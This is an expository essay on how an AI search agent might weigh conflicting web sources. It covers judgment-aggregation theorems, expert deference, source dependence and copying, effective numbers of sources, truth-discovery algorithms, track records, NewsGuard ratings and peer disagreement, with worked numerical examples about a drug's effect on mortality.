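List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that judges at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. It requires the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts each claim or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No rule for combining judgments can guarantee this and also meet three conditions:

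- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided that each individual's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which individual holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the individuals' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

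An agent that settles every sub-claim by majority meets all three conditions, so for some sets of sources its report will contradict itself, even if each source is consistent with itself and every sentence has majority support. This follows from the theorem and hasn't been measured, so we don't know from it how often real agents make this mistake. A capable model might also notice the contradiction and fix it.

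A developer has to give something up to rule out the problem, and List and Pettit discuss several options. The agent could decide the basic claims first and derive the rest, so in the table it would report that the drug works in both sexes. This gives up systematicity, and the result depends on which claims the agent treats as basic. It could follow a single source on everything, which gives up anonymity and resembles the first policy. Or it could accept only claims with very broad support and leave the others undecided. To guarantee consistency, support must exceed two thirds for three claims and 29 in 30 for thirty claims. With the three sources above, the agent would have nothing to report.

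The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes another approach, which computer scientists developed for merging conflicting databases. Some of their methods look for the consistent set of answers closest to the sources' answers. If the closest set is the one that changes the fewest individual answers, the example ends in a three-way tie, because adopting any one source's answers means changing four answers in total from the other two.

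Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, a linear pool gives two thirds for men, two thirds for women and one third for both, which are compatible. The contradiction returns if the agent turns every probability above one half into a plain yes and every other one into a no. An agent that averages its sources' opinions should therefore keep the probabilities in its answer, or at least words such as "probably".

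### Deciding whose opinions to count

Counting and averaging both require the agent to decide whose opinions to include. Goldman doesn't think a layperson would be justified in siding with creationist scientists just because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, at least if she knew roughly how each group forms its beliefs. How reliable the members of each group are, and how independently they think, matters more than how many there are. He accepts that numbers may be decisive when nearly all experts agree, but thinks more even splits are far more common.

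In a public discussion of the same problem in 2018, Oliver Habryka asked whether someone deferring on the existence of God should trust theologians, who have thought about it most. Lewis added that most people believe in God, that philosophers in general tend not to, and that philosophers of religion mostly do. He conceded that a person can "gerrymander" the group of experts to get the answer they want. In his 2017 essay, he had put the probability that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounted popular belief, because people don't form it independently, and the views of philosophers of religion, because believers may be more likely to enter that field. He would have reached a very different consensus if he had discounted these groups differently.

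Lewis replies that nobody can start without some judgment about who is reliable, but that a rough first judgment is enough and can be revised later, just as scientists needed their eyes to build the first instruments and then used the instruments to correct their eyes. To choose between rival groups, Lewis suggests that an outsider could ask whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or which side a third party with access to both believed. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was coming. The US and German governments both acted on the physicists' view.

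These tests would also help with creationism, since an agent can look up what courts, science academies and biologists from religious backgrounds concluded after hearing both sides. The reply is good, but the agent then needs evidence about credentials, independence or track records before it can start counting. It also leaves room for gerrymandering, by choosing the group for the answer it gives. The obvious safeguard is to choose the group before learning its answer, but this is difficult for a search agent because it usually finds out who the experts are and what they think on the same page. A developer could choose the group in advance, for example by specifying that economists' surveys should guide answers about the effects of a minimum wage.

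## Count only sources that are independent of one another

The multiplicative pool gave the drug a 98% chance of lowering mortality because it treated one article and its four reprints as five pieces of evidence. Under the third policy, the agent traces each page's answer to its source and weights each page only for what it adds to the pages already counted.

Many philosophers take this rule for granted. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes Adam Elga, who thinks it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should move us only to the extent that we consider it independent of those we have already taken into account. But the rule has critics, and it is hard to apply.

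### The guru, the rumour and the proof

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Anyone who knows this learns nothing from the followers' agreement, even if there are thousands of them. This holds even if the guru is right 80% of the time, which makes each follower right 80% of the time too. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it if they all accepted it uncritically from the same source.

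Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two sources each asserting it. The ratio for X alone is

P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)

The probability that both sources assert H is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X does. The ratio for both together is therefore

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

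The left-hand bracket is the ratio for X alone, so anything Y adds must come from the right-hand bracket. If Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false. The right-hand bracket is then 1 ÷ 1, and the ratio for both sources equals the ratio for X alone.

The same is true of followers who agree only some of the time. Suppose a website reprints 40% of X's articles, chosen to fit the space. It is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, so the bracket is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. In one of Barnett's examples, a student rolls a die, writes the opposite of his neighbour's answer if he gets a six, and copies it otherwise. He is right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but someone who has already seen the neighbour's answer learns only whether the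 student rolled a six.

Source Y doesn't have to be fully independent of source X to add weight. It only has to be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, which Goldman calls partial conditional independence. Barnett describes a student who copies his neighbour's answer but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake in it. He agrees with all of her right answers and half of her wrong ones, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. His agreement therefore adds some weight, but less than that of an independent source that is right 80% of the time, for which the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

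A source can earn this extra weight without avoiding X. It can run a separate experiment, or it can study X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and agree only after finding that they fail. A reviewer who reanalyses the data from someone else's trial is using the second method.

### The seven pages

In the drug example, each original source has a likelihood ratio of 4 for a yes and one quarter for a no, and the starting odds are 1 to 1. The result depends almost entirely on how the pages are related:

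| What the agent assumes | Odds for yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All seven pages are independent | 4⁵ ÷ 4² = 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| B, C, D and E copied A without checking | 4 ÷ 4² = 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| B, C, D and E relied on a single check that catches half of A's errors | (4 × 2) ÷ 4² = 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| B, C, D and E each made a separate check of that kind | (4 × 2⁴) ÷ 4² = 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| B, C, D and E copied A, and F copied G | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

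B to E are plain reprints, so 0.20 is the right figure, and the agent should answer that the drug probably doesn't lower mortality. An agent that deferred to the health agency would give the same answer with the same confidence. The two policies give different answers in the earlier variation where G sides with A, because the odds are then 4 to 1 that the drug lowers mortality.

The fourth row shows that reprints can sometimes be good evidence. If four editors each tested A's claim separately before publishing it, their agreement would reverse the answer. An agent should be slow to assume they did, partly because it sees only the sites that ran the article. Any editors who rejected the claim after checking it would have given evidence against it, but they probably published nothing for a search engine to find.

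The last row shows why the agent should also check the side with fewer pages. Health agencies often base their conclusions on other people's studies. If F only repeated G's finding, each side would have one independent source, and the agent would be back at 50%.

### Followers who choose well whom to follow

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt describe his example in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. People who get their forecast from a particular meteorologist may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists. If many sensible people trust her because they know her past forecasts were accurate, a newcomer has more reason to trust her too, even though none of them has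 independent evidence about tomorrow's weather.

Coady is right about the meteorologist, but the example seems compatible with Goldman's proof. Suppose A is equally likely to be a strong source, right 90% of the time, or a mediocre one, right 70% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which. On average A is still right 80% of the time. B's editor can always tell which kind of source A is and reprints only strong ones. A has a 56% chance of being strong if its answer is true, but only a 25% chance if the answer is false, because mediocre sources make most of the mistakes. B is therefore 2.25 times as likely to reprint a true answer as a false one, so B isn't a non-discriminating reflector.

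The odds from A and B together are 4 × 2.25, or 9 to 1, the same as for a single source with 90% reliability. If the editors at C, D and E are as perceptive as B's, their reprints add nothing, because B's reprint has already shown that A is strong. F and G, on the other side, bring the final odds to 9 to 16, a probability of 0.36, so the answer is still no even if the editors at all four sites judge sources perfectly.

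Barnett distinguishes judging a source to be reliable from then agreeing with it. Suppose we already know that a student, Chad, looked into his classmate Beth's ability and decided to copy her. His opinion of her is a reason to trust her answers, and would still be one if he fell ill and missed the exam. If he does copy a particular answer, that gives us no further reason to trust it. A search agent could likewise treat a careful newspaper's decision to use a research group's work as modest evidence that the group is reliable, and count that evidence once.

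Jennifer Lackey, who proposed treating experts as advisers, objects to the principle more generally. She considers cases where one person relies completely on another who is equally well informed and competent. Lackey thinks the follower's agreement adds support if she assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. If the follower merely parrots the source, her agreement adds nothing, but Lackey's explanation is that she is being irrational and so isn't the source's equal. Lackey therefore sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

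Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Suppose a chick's sex can be judged by two methods, each right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn uses the bird's head movements and says it is female. Millions of others use its strut and say it is male. Even if they have never met, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's judgment, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree. Since Dawn's method is equally reliable, the chance that the bird is male is 50%.

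Barnett concludes that what matters is whether one opinion was predictable from another, whatever the causal connection between them. This seems right, and it makes the agent's task harder because checking sources for shared wording isn't enough. Two teams that run the same statistical analysis on the same trial data will get the same answer, including any mistake, even if they write their papers separately.

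His account also covers pages that summarise other pages. If three independent sources are each right 80% of the time, a round-up that always reports their majority view is right about 90% of the time. An agent that reads only one page does best with the round-up, but an agent that has read all three sources learns nothing more from it. The same is true of another AI system's answer based on the same pages.

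### What to assume when the agent can't tell

An agent often won't know how its sources are related. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should presume independence unless we have evidence against it. He reasoned that if we know nothing about whether a factor affects a probability, we may provisionally treat it as irrelevant. This presumption would let a novice count experts without evidence that they are independent.

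Goldman answers that novices usually know something relevant. They can reasonably expect that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group, even if they have never influenced each other. He is willing to presume partial independence among scientists who routinely criticise one another's work. It would be hard to presume the same of websites that carry health news.

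In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) reach a conclusion almost opposite to Pollock's. They consider a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is on its own but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the strategy that does best under the worst possible correlation. With two possible states of the world and two actions, that strategy is to use one source and ignore the others. In the drug example, an agent that picked A, F or G in advance would be right 80% of the time, however the sources were correlated.

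Both defaults are extreme. Pollock's would give 0.985 for the seven pages, and the cautious strategy would discard real evidence if F and G had run separate trials. Planning for the worst case is sensible when nobody can investigate, but a search agent can usually open the references and see which trials each page relies on.

### Shared evidence and the effective number of sources

Sources can also make the same mistake because the same outside factor influenced them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. No juror influences another, yet one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day is sunny, and so that the next juror will acquit too. This holds even when we know whether the defendant is guilty, so the votes aren't conditionally independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires them to be. Shared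 evidence, such as a convincing liar's testimony, has the same effect.

Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest treating votes as independent only after accounting for all their common causes. This makes the independence assumption plausible, but Condorcet's jury theorem also requires voters to be more often right than wrong, and they won't be when their shared evidence is misleading. A very large group is therefore only as reliable as its evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the published trials of a drug point the wrong way, perhaps because its maker never released the unfavourable ones. However many competent reviewers read those trials, the majority will have at least about a 10% chance of being wrong.

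For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of more sources. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average, a measure of its typical squared error, is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times the variance of a single estimate. For independent estimates, it would be 1 ÷ n times. The n estimates are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

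effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

If the errors in twenty pages have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the pages are worth about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more pages can never raise that above two, because the limit is 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution.

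INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If their errors are correlated to the same degree, averaging a hundred managers' forecasts reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation and found that a model with equally correlated errors fitted almost perfectly. Averaging more forecasts helped, especially for inflation, but most of the gain came from the first five to ten.

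The formula is only a rough guide for a search agent. Web pages aren't equally accurate or equally correlated, and many give a verdict instead of a number. Estimating r also requires many past questions that the same sources answered. Still, the formula suggests that an agent with twenty similar pages would usually learn more from one page with a different origin than from twenty more like them.

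### How shared errors reveal copying

In 2009 the computer scientists Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava published an algorithm for detecting copying between databases that disagree. It uses the same reasoning as a teacher checking for cheating. Two students who give the same right answers may both have studied, but two who give the same unusual wrong answers probably didn't work separately. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying because, as Barnett points out, two students who are each right five times in six will agree at least two thirds of the time even if they have never met.

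Suppose two sites are each wrong on 20% of questions, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, that rises to about 16%. Each shared wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds that one site copies from the other by about 40. A shared right answer multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

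The algorithm has to identify wrong answers to find the copies, but finding the copies is supposed to help it identify the wrong answers. Dong and her colleagues' program therefore starts with a guess at the true answers. It then estimates how accurate each source is and which sources copy, gives less weight to probable copies, and guesses the answers again, repeating these steps until the results settle. This can still fail if the copies outnumber the other sources by so much that the program treats their shared errors as true.

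The same researchers soon extended the method to sources that change over time and to chains of copying. In 2015 Dong and others at Google published a way to estimate the accuracy of websites from the facts they state. It covered millions of pages, but they left detecting copying between sites at that scale for later work. These methods compare entries in a table, such as a book's authors or a flight's arrival time. A language model can also read prose, follow a link to the original study and detect that two articles quote the same press release. But language models have also made copying harder to spot, because they can rewrite an article without keeping any of its phrases.

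Copied errors may remain even after a source rewrites the text. A shared wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of copying, because there is only one way to be wrong. With the figures above, it multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. Shared errors in details are much stronger evidence. If A gives the number of patients in a trial as 4,812 when the registry says 4,182, and B to E all repeat 4,812, they almost certainly got the number from A or from whatever misled A. The agent should make this comparison claim by claim, because a site may copy its health news from a news agency but report local news itself.

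### When opposed camps agree

Agreement between two sources can also be stronger evidence than it would be if they were independent. Barnett imagines two contrarians who are each right five times in six but disagree as often as their accuracy allows. They are both right on two thirds of questions and split on the rest, so whenever they agree, they are right. He admits that this is unrealistic, but it is more plausible that two people with complementary skills would rarely make mistakes on the same questions.

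Agreement between two sources can be much stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. If two independent sources are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right. If their weaknesses differ enough that they are both wrong on only 1%, they are both right on 61%, and the odds rise to 61 to 1.

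Opposed camps might be independent of each other. Suppose a drug's manufacturer and a research group that has criticised the drug for years both conclude that it lowers mortality. The manufacturer may be too ready to accept that conclusion and the critics too ready to reject it, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Most of the extra weight comes from the critics, who had a reason to reach the opposite conclusion, since the manufacturer's conclusion would be weak evidence by itself.

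Agreement between two hostile camps isn't always independent confirmation. Both may have relied on the same faulty trial, or they may agree for incompatible reasons. If one camp infers that a drug saves lives because it thinks the drug prevents strokes, the other because it thinks the drug prevents infections, and each has good evidence against the other's explanation, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. It would be stronger if each camp had run its own trial and counted the deaths, because the results wouldn't depend on which explanation was right.

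## Trust the sources with the best track record

In the drug example, each original source is right 80% of the time. Under the fourth policy, the agent would estimate such figures from the sources' records on past questions. It would then give more weight to sources with better records or, in the strictest version, follow only the source with the best record.

### How a novice can check an expert

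Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has, but he sees a puzzle in using them. To score an expert's past answers, someone has to know the right ones, and a novice can't judge answers in the field.

His solution is that a question can be beyond novices at one time and easy for them later. For example, only someone with astronomical training can work out today whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If a person keeps getting such predictions right, others can infer that she has special knowledge, even if they never understand her method.

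Luck is a less plausible explanation for a good track record when each question has many possible answers. A doctor who cures an ailment has picked one medicine out of tens of thousands, but a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. If 100 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about five would get at least eight right.

A short track record is also weak evidence of how good a source is. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a source is right 80% of the time or only 60%. The better source is only 2.5 times as likely as the worse one to get exactly eight out of ten questions right, but about 97 times as likely to get exactly forty out of fifty right.

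Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally learn the track records of disputing experts. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's past. A search agent can look for old forecasts and retractions in minutes, though it will find only what people published and left online.

### When early luck passes for expertise

The philosopher Huang writes in *Track Records* that laypeople rarely know what an expert believed in the past, and can't assess those beliefs when they do. A common suggestion is to trust whoever other experts trust, since experts can judge one another's records. Huang built a computer model to test whether this works when the records are complete and public.

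In the model, simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her estimate, with some random error. She then moves her estimate toward the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. The scientists differ in how error-prone they are, how much weight they give their colleagues' opinions and how many colleagues they consult. A scientist's record is her average score for predicting the tosses. A forecast of 30% heads, for example, scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads.

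Listening to the best performers made the group less accurate on average than when everyone worked alone. It also greatly weakened the link between being trusted and being accurate. Some scientists had good early records through luck, and their mistaken opinions spread. Once most of the group held similar opinions, their records were too similar to show who was more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who believes 70% and one who believes 72% will have almost the same score.

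Waiting for 50 tosses before listening to anyone made the group much more accurate. Having half the scientists choose their advisers at random helped less. When nobody listened to anyone, track records became a good guide to accuracy as they grew longer, so the model doesn't show that they are useless. But a search agent reads sources that have already influenced one another, and some of the most respected may owe their standing to early luck. Huang also points to a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to trust.

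### Estimating reliability and truth together

The copy-detection program described earlier belongs to a family of methods that estimate reliability without a list of right answers. Computer scientists call this truth discovery, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the general procedure. A simple version has four steps:

1. Give every source the same weight.
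2. For each question, accept the answer whose supporters have the most total weight.
3. Set each source's weight to the share of its answers that match the accepted ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The survey illustrates the idea with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Source 2 is right about all of them.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
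|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

With equal weights, the majority decides every case except Gandhi's, a three-way tie that we can ignore. The five accepted answers include one mistake, Kenya for Obama. Source 1 matches two of the five, so its weight becomes 0.4. Sources 2 and 3 match four each, so theirs become 0.8. In the next round, Kenya gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and Hawaii gets 0.8. No answer changes, so the procedure stops with the mistake in place and rates Source 3 as highly as Source 2.

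Li and colleagues present this table as a case where truth discovery finds Hawaii and a majority vote doesn't. But the table alone can't justify that result, because Source 2 disagrees with both other sources on Obama, Source 3 does the same on Washington, and nothing else in the pattern of agreement favours either of them. One outside fact is enough to separate the two. If the agent already knows that Obama was born in Hawaii, the weights become 0.2, 1 and 0.6, and the next round gets all six birthplaces right, including Gandhi's.

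According to the survey, giving sources equal starting weights makes the result depend on the majority, but even a few known answers help. In one difficult task it cites, 62% of the correct answers came from just one or two of the 18 competing systems. Most of the methods also assume a source is equally reliable on every question, though a website can be excellent on flight times and poor on medicine. Some methods estimate reliability separately by topic.

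### From Google's web-wide scores to retrieval systems

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google made the largest early attempt to score the web this way. They used software to extract 2.8 billion facts, such as a person's nationality, from web pages. Their model estimated which facts were true and which pages were accurate, while allowing for the software's mistakes, which were far more common than errors on the pages. The model scored 119 million pages. One measure of its error fell by roughly half when its starting accuracy estimates came from a comparison with Freebase, a database of known facts, instead of a default of 80%.

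The accuracy scores had almost no relation to Google's link-based PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, some sites scored well by getting trivial facts right, such as a Hindi film site that gave the language of each film as Hindi, and a high score earned that way is little reason to believe what a site says about a drug.

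More recent work applies truth discovery to language models that retrieve documents before answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model answers a set of test questions from each source separately, and an algorithm much like the one above estimates the sources' reliability. On the question of when a television series would return, two sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. The system correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the source giving that date at 0.89 and that of the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

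Most of the tests used simulated sources. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) notes that public data sets with complete right answers are hard to obtain. In a test with nine sources, each right either 10% or 90% of the time, majority voting became much less accurate once more than four were unreliable, while the new system stayed much more accurate. That result may not hold for unreliable sources that copy one another.

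Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on real people. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66% and the true figure 74%. These are good estimates, but the method checked claims against Google News, which may have returned fact-checkers' articles about the same claims. PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check, so its figure doesn't describe everything the politician says. The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, which have few other sources to compare.

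A reliable source can suddenly start publishing falsehoods, for example after a hacker takes over an account. The CDC's page on autism and vaccines raises the same problem, because its good record from the years of specialist review would still have counted in its favour the day after the page changed. Updating reliability scores frequently could help. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that revises its scores for sources after every query. The system also consults sources in proportion to how useful they have been, so it will consult a source more often if that source was lucky early on.

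An easier method is to set the scores in advance. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source. On 120 health documents, precision among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. But because these reliability scores rate types of source rather than each source's track record, the method is closer to the first policy, deferring to official status.

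### How NewsGuard rates a news site

A developer can also buy ratings. NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, employs journalists to score news and information sites, and NewsGuard says that leading AI companies use its data. (It also audits chatbots, which a later section covers.) NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
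| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives information about them | 5 |

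NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none. Its analysts ask the publisher for comment before failing a site on any criterion, and they publish their reasons. NewsGuard considers sites that score below 60 unreliable. It doesn't score sites that mainly host users' posts, which is a significant gap for agents whose search results include a lot of Reddit and YouTube.

The score only partly measures a site's track record, so an agent would be wrong to treat it as the probability that the site is right. A site that fails just the first two criteria, because it often publishes falsehoods, still gets 60 points and the label "Credible with Exceptions". An accurate but anonymous site could lose 17.5 points for not naming its owner, editors and writers. It could lose another 12.5 if it published no corrections in the past year, even if it had made no mistakes.

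Critics on the American right accuse NewsGuard of bias against conservative outlets, according to InfluenceWatch, and the company denies it. NewsGuard's criteria don't mention political positions, but applying them requires judging which topics are important and when a claim is misleading enough to matter. People with different politics may well judge these differently.

The dispute reached the courts in February 2026, when NewsGuard sued the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating alleged advertising boycotts of conservative sites. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) said that the conservative company Newsmax had urged the FTC to restrict the use of NewsGuard's ratings, and that other conservative outlets score higher than Newsmax. The FTC closed the investigation in April, after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings to decide where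 to buy ads (The Washington Times, 2026). In October, NewsGuard was still seeking an injunction against a similar condition on another agency's merger, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

Research gives some support to NewsGuard's side. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* reports that Lühring, a researcher, found no systematic political slant in which sites NewsGuard leaves out. American sites, especially right-leaning ones, scored lower than sites in other countries, which Lühring attributes to small partisan sites that lack editorial and transparency practices. In an earlier comparison, published in 2023, Lin and colleagues found that different organisations' ratings of news sites largely agree.

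This agreement makes it unlikely that NewsGuard's scores are just one company's opinion. It is weaker evidence that the scores are unbiased, because raters who share criteria and assumptions could make the same mistakes. A more direct test would have people of different politics check random claims from high-scoring and low-scoring sites without knowing where the claims came from.

### Where track records help

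Track records are most useful when the same sources answer many similar questions and the answers soon become known, as with weather forecasts, price predictions and release dates. Any comparison of sources should use the same questions for each, since, as Huang points out, a top scientist who works only on very hard problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague.

The policy helps much less with slow questions, such as whether a drug prevents deaths over twenty years, and with one-off questions, such as what caused a particular financial crisis. There may be nothing to score on questions of value, because no later event will show who was right.

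To use track records on the seven pages, the agent would need past questions about drugs and mortality that A, F and G all answered before better evidence settled them. If each had been right 80% of the time, their records would be equal, and F and G together would outweigh A. A would outweigh both only if it were right more than 94% of the time, as the health agency had to be in the earlier variation. If A were right 85% of the time and F and G stayed at 80%, an agent using the strictest version of the policy, which follows only the single best source, would answer yes, although the combined evidence gives the drug only a 26% chance of lowering mortality.

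It would take a long record to show that A is right 94% of the time rather than 80%. A source that is right 94% of the time would be only about five times as likely as one that is right 80% of the time to get ten out of ten, but about 53 times as likely to get 47 out of 50. Few research groups have studied fifty drugs whose effect on mortality is now known. The agent would also need a fair way to decide which answers were right. If it used the health agency's verdicts, F would score 100% automatically.

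Truth discovery doesn't need an answer key, but the reprints would distort its ratings. Suppose B to E had also reprinted A's articles about many earlier drugs. A's answer would win every vote, so the algorithm would rate A to E as 100% reliable. It would rate F and G at only 68%, because each would agree with A on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). More rounds wouldn't correct this. If the agent removed the reprints first, the algorithm would rate A, F and G at 84% each, close to their true 80%, and its answer would be no.

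## Let the agent judge the arguments itself

The first four policies let an agent choose between sources without deciding who has the better case. Under the fifth, the agent reads each side's reasons, checks what it can and adopts the conclusion that the evidence seems to support. It still has to trust sources for many facts, such as the number of deaths in a trial, but it doesn't accept a conclusion just because a source holds it.

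### Whether the agent is a novice

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if it belongs to the field and a novice can't tell whether it is true. He calls it exoteric if a novice can check it. In a paper on the drug, "the manufacturer paid for this trial" is exoteric, while "a fall in this protein predicts a fall in mortality" is esoteric for most readers.

A statement that is esoteric for a user can be exoteric for the agent. A language model can interpret most medical vocabulary, recalculate a result from the published figures and compare a paper with the plan the researchers registered before the trial. This gives it some access to what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, in which a hearer believes a conclusion because she has good grounds for the premises and sees that they support it.

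A novice usually has to rely on indirect justification, judging which expert is probably right by how well each one answers objections. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A search agent also rarely sees a debate. It finds pages written at different times, and a page that ignores an objection may predate it. The case for this policy therefore depends mostly on direct justification.

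### Judging sources by one's own opinions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Goldman cites, calls the way scientists assess one another "calibration." In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions on the subject. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists she has already assessed directly.

Calibration is only as reliable as the judge's own opinions. Suppose an agent wants to tell a source that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, on yes-or-no questions where everyone's errors are independent. If the agent itself is right 95% of the time, it will agree with the better source on 77% of questions and with the worse one on 59%. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, it will agree with them on 56% and 52%, and it would need many more questions to detect the difference.

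### When an equally good judge disagrees

Suppose the agent has read the evidence, and a source equally good at interpreting it reaches the opposite conclusion. On the equal-weight view, the agent should give both opinions the same weight. Gregory Lewis's epistemic modesty, described earlier, is a version of this view. The view is convincing when two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. Neither has reason to trust her own eyes more, so both should suspend judgment.

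In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011) accepts that verdict but rejects the general view. Suppose two people have the same evidence, which makes a claim unlikely. One reads it correctly and gives the claim a probability of 0.2, while the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. The equal-weight view moves both to 0.5, so the evidence they started from no longer makes any difference. The view does even worse when both people misread the evidence. If the evidence supports a probability of only 0.3 but they arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, the view moves both to 0.8. Two language models that learned from much the same text could easily both misread evidence in this way.

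Kelly's alternative is the total-evidence view, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and other people's judgments of it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. She should become less confident, because she knows people can make mistakes without noticing. But a correct proof is very strong evidence, so one colleague's dissent shouldn't bring her down to 50%. As more peers respond, their opinions count for more, and they can eventually outweigh the original evidence almost completely.

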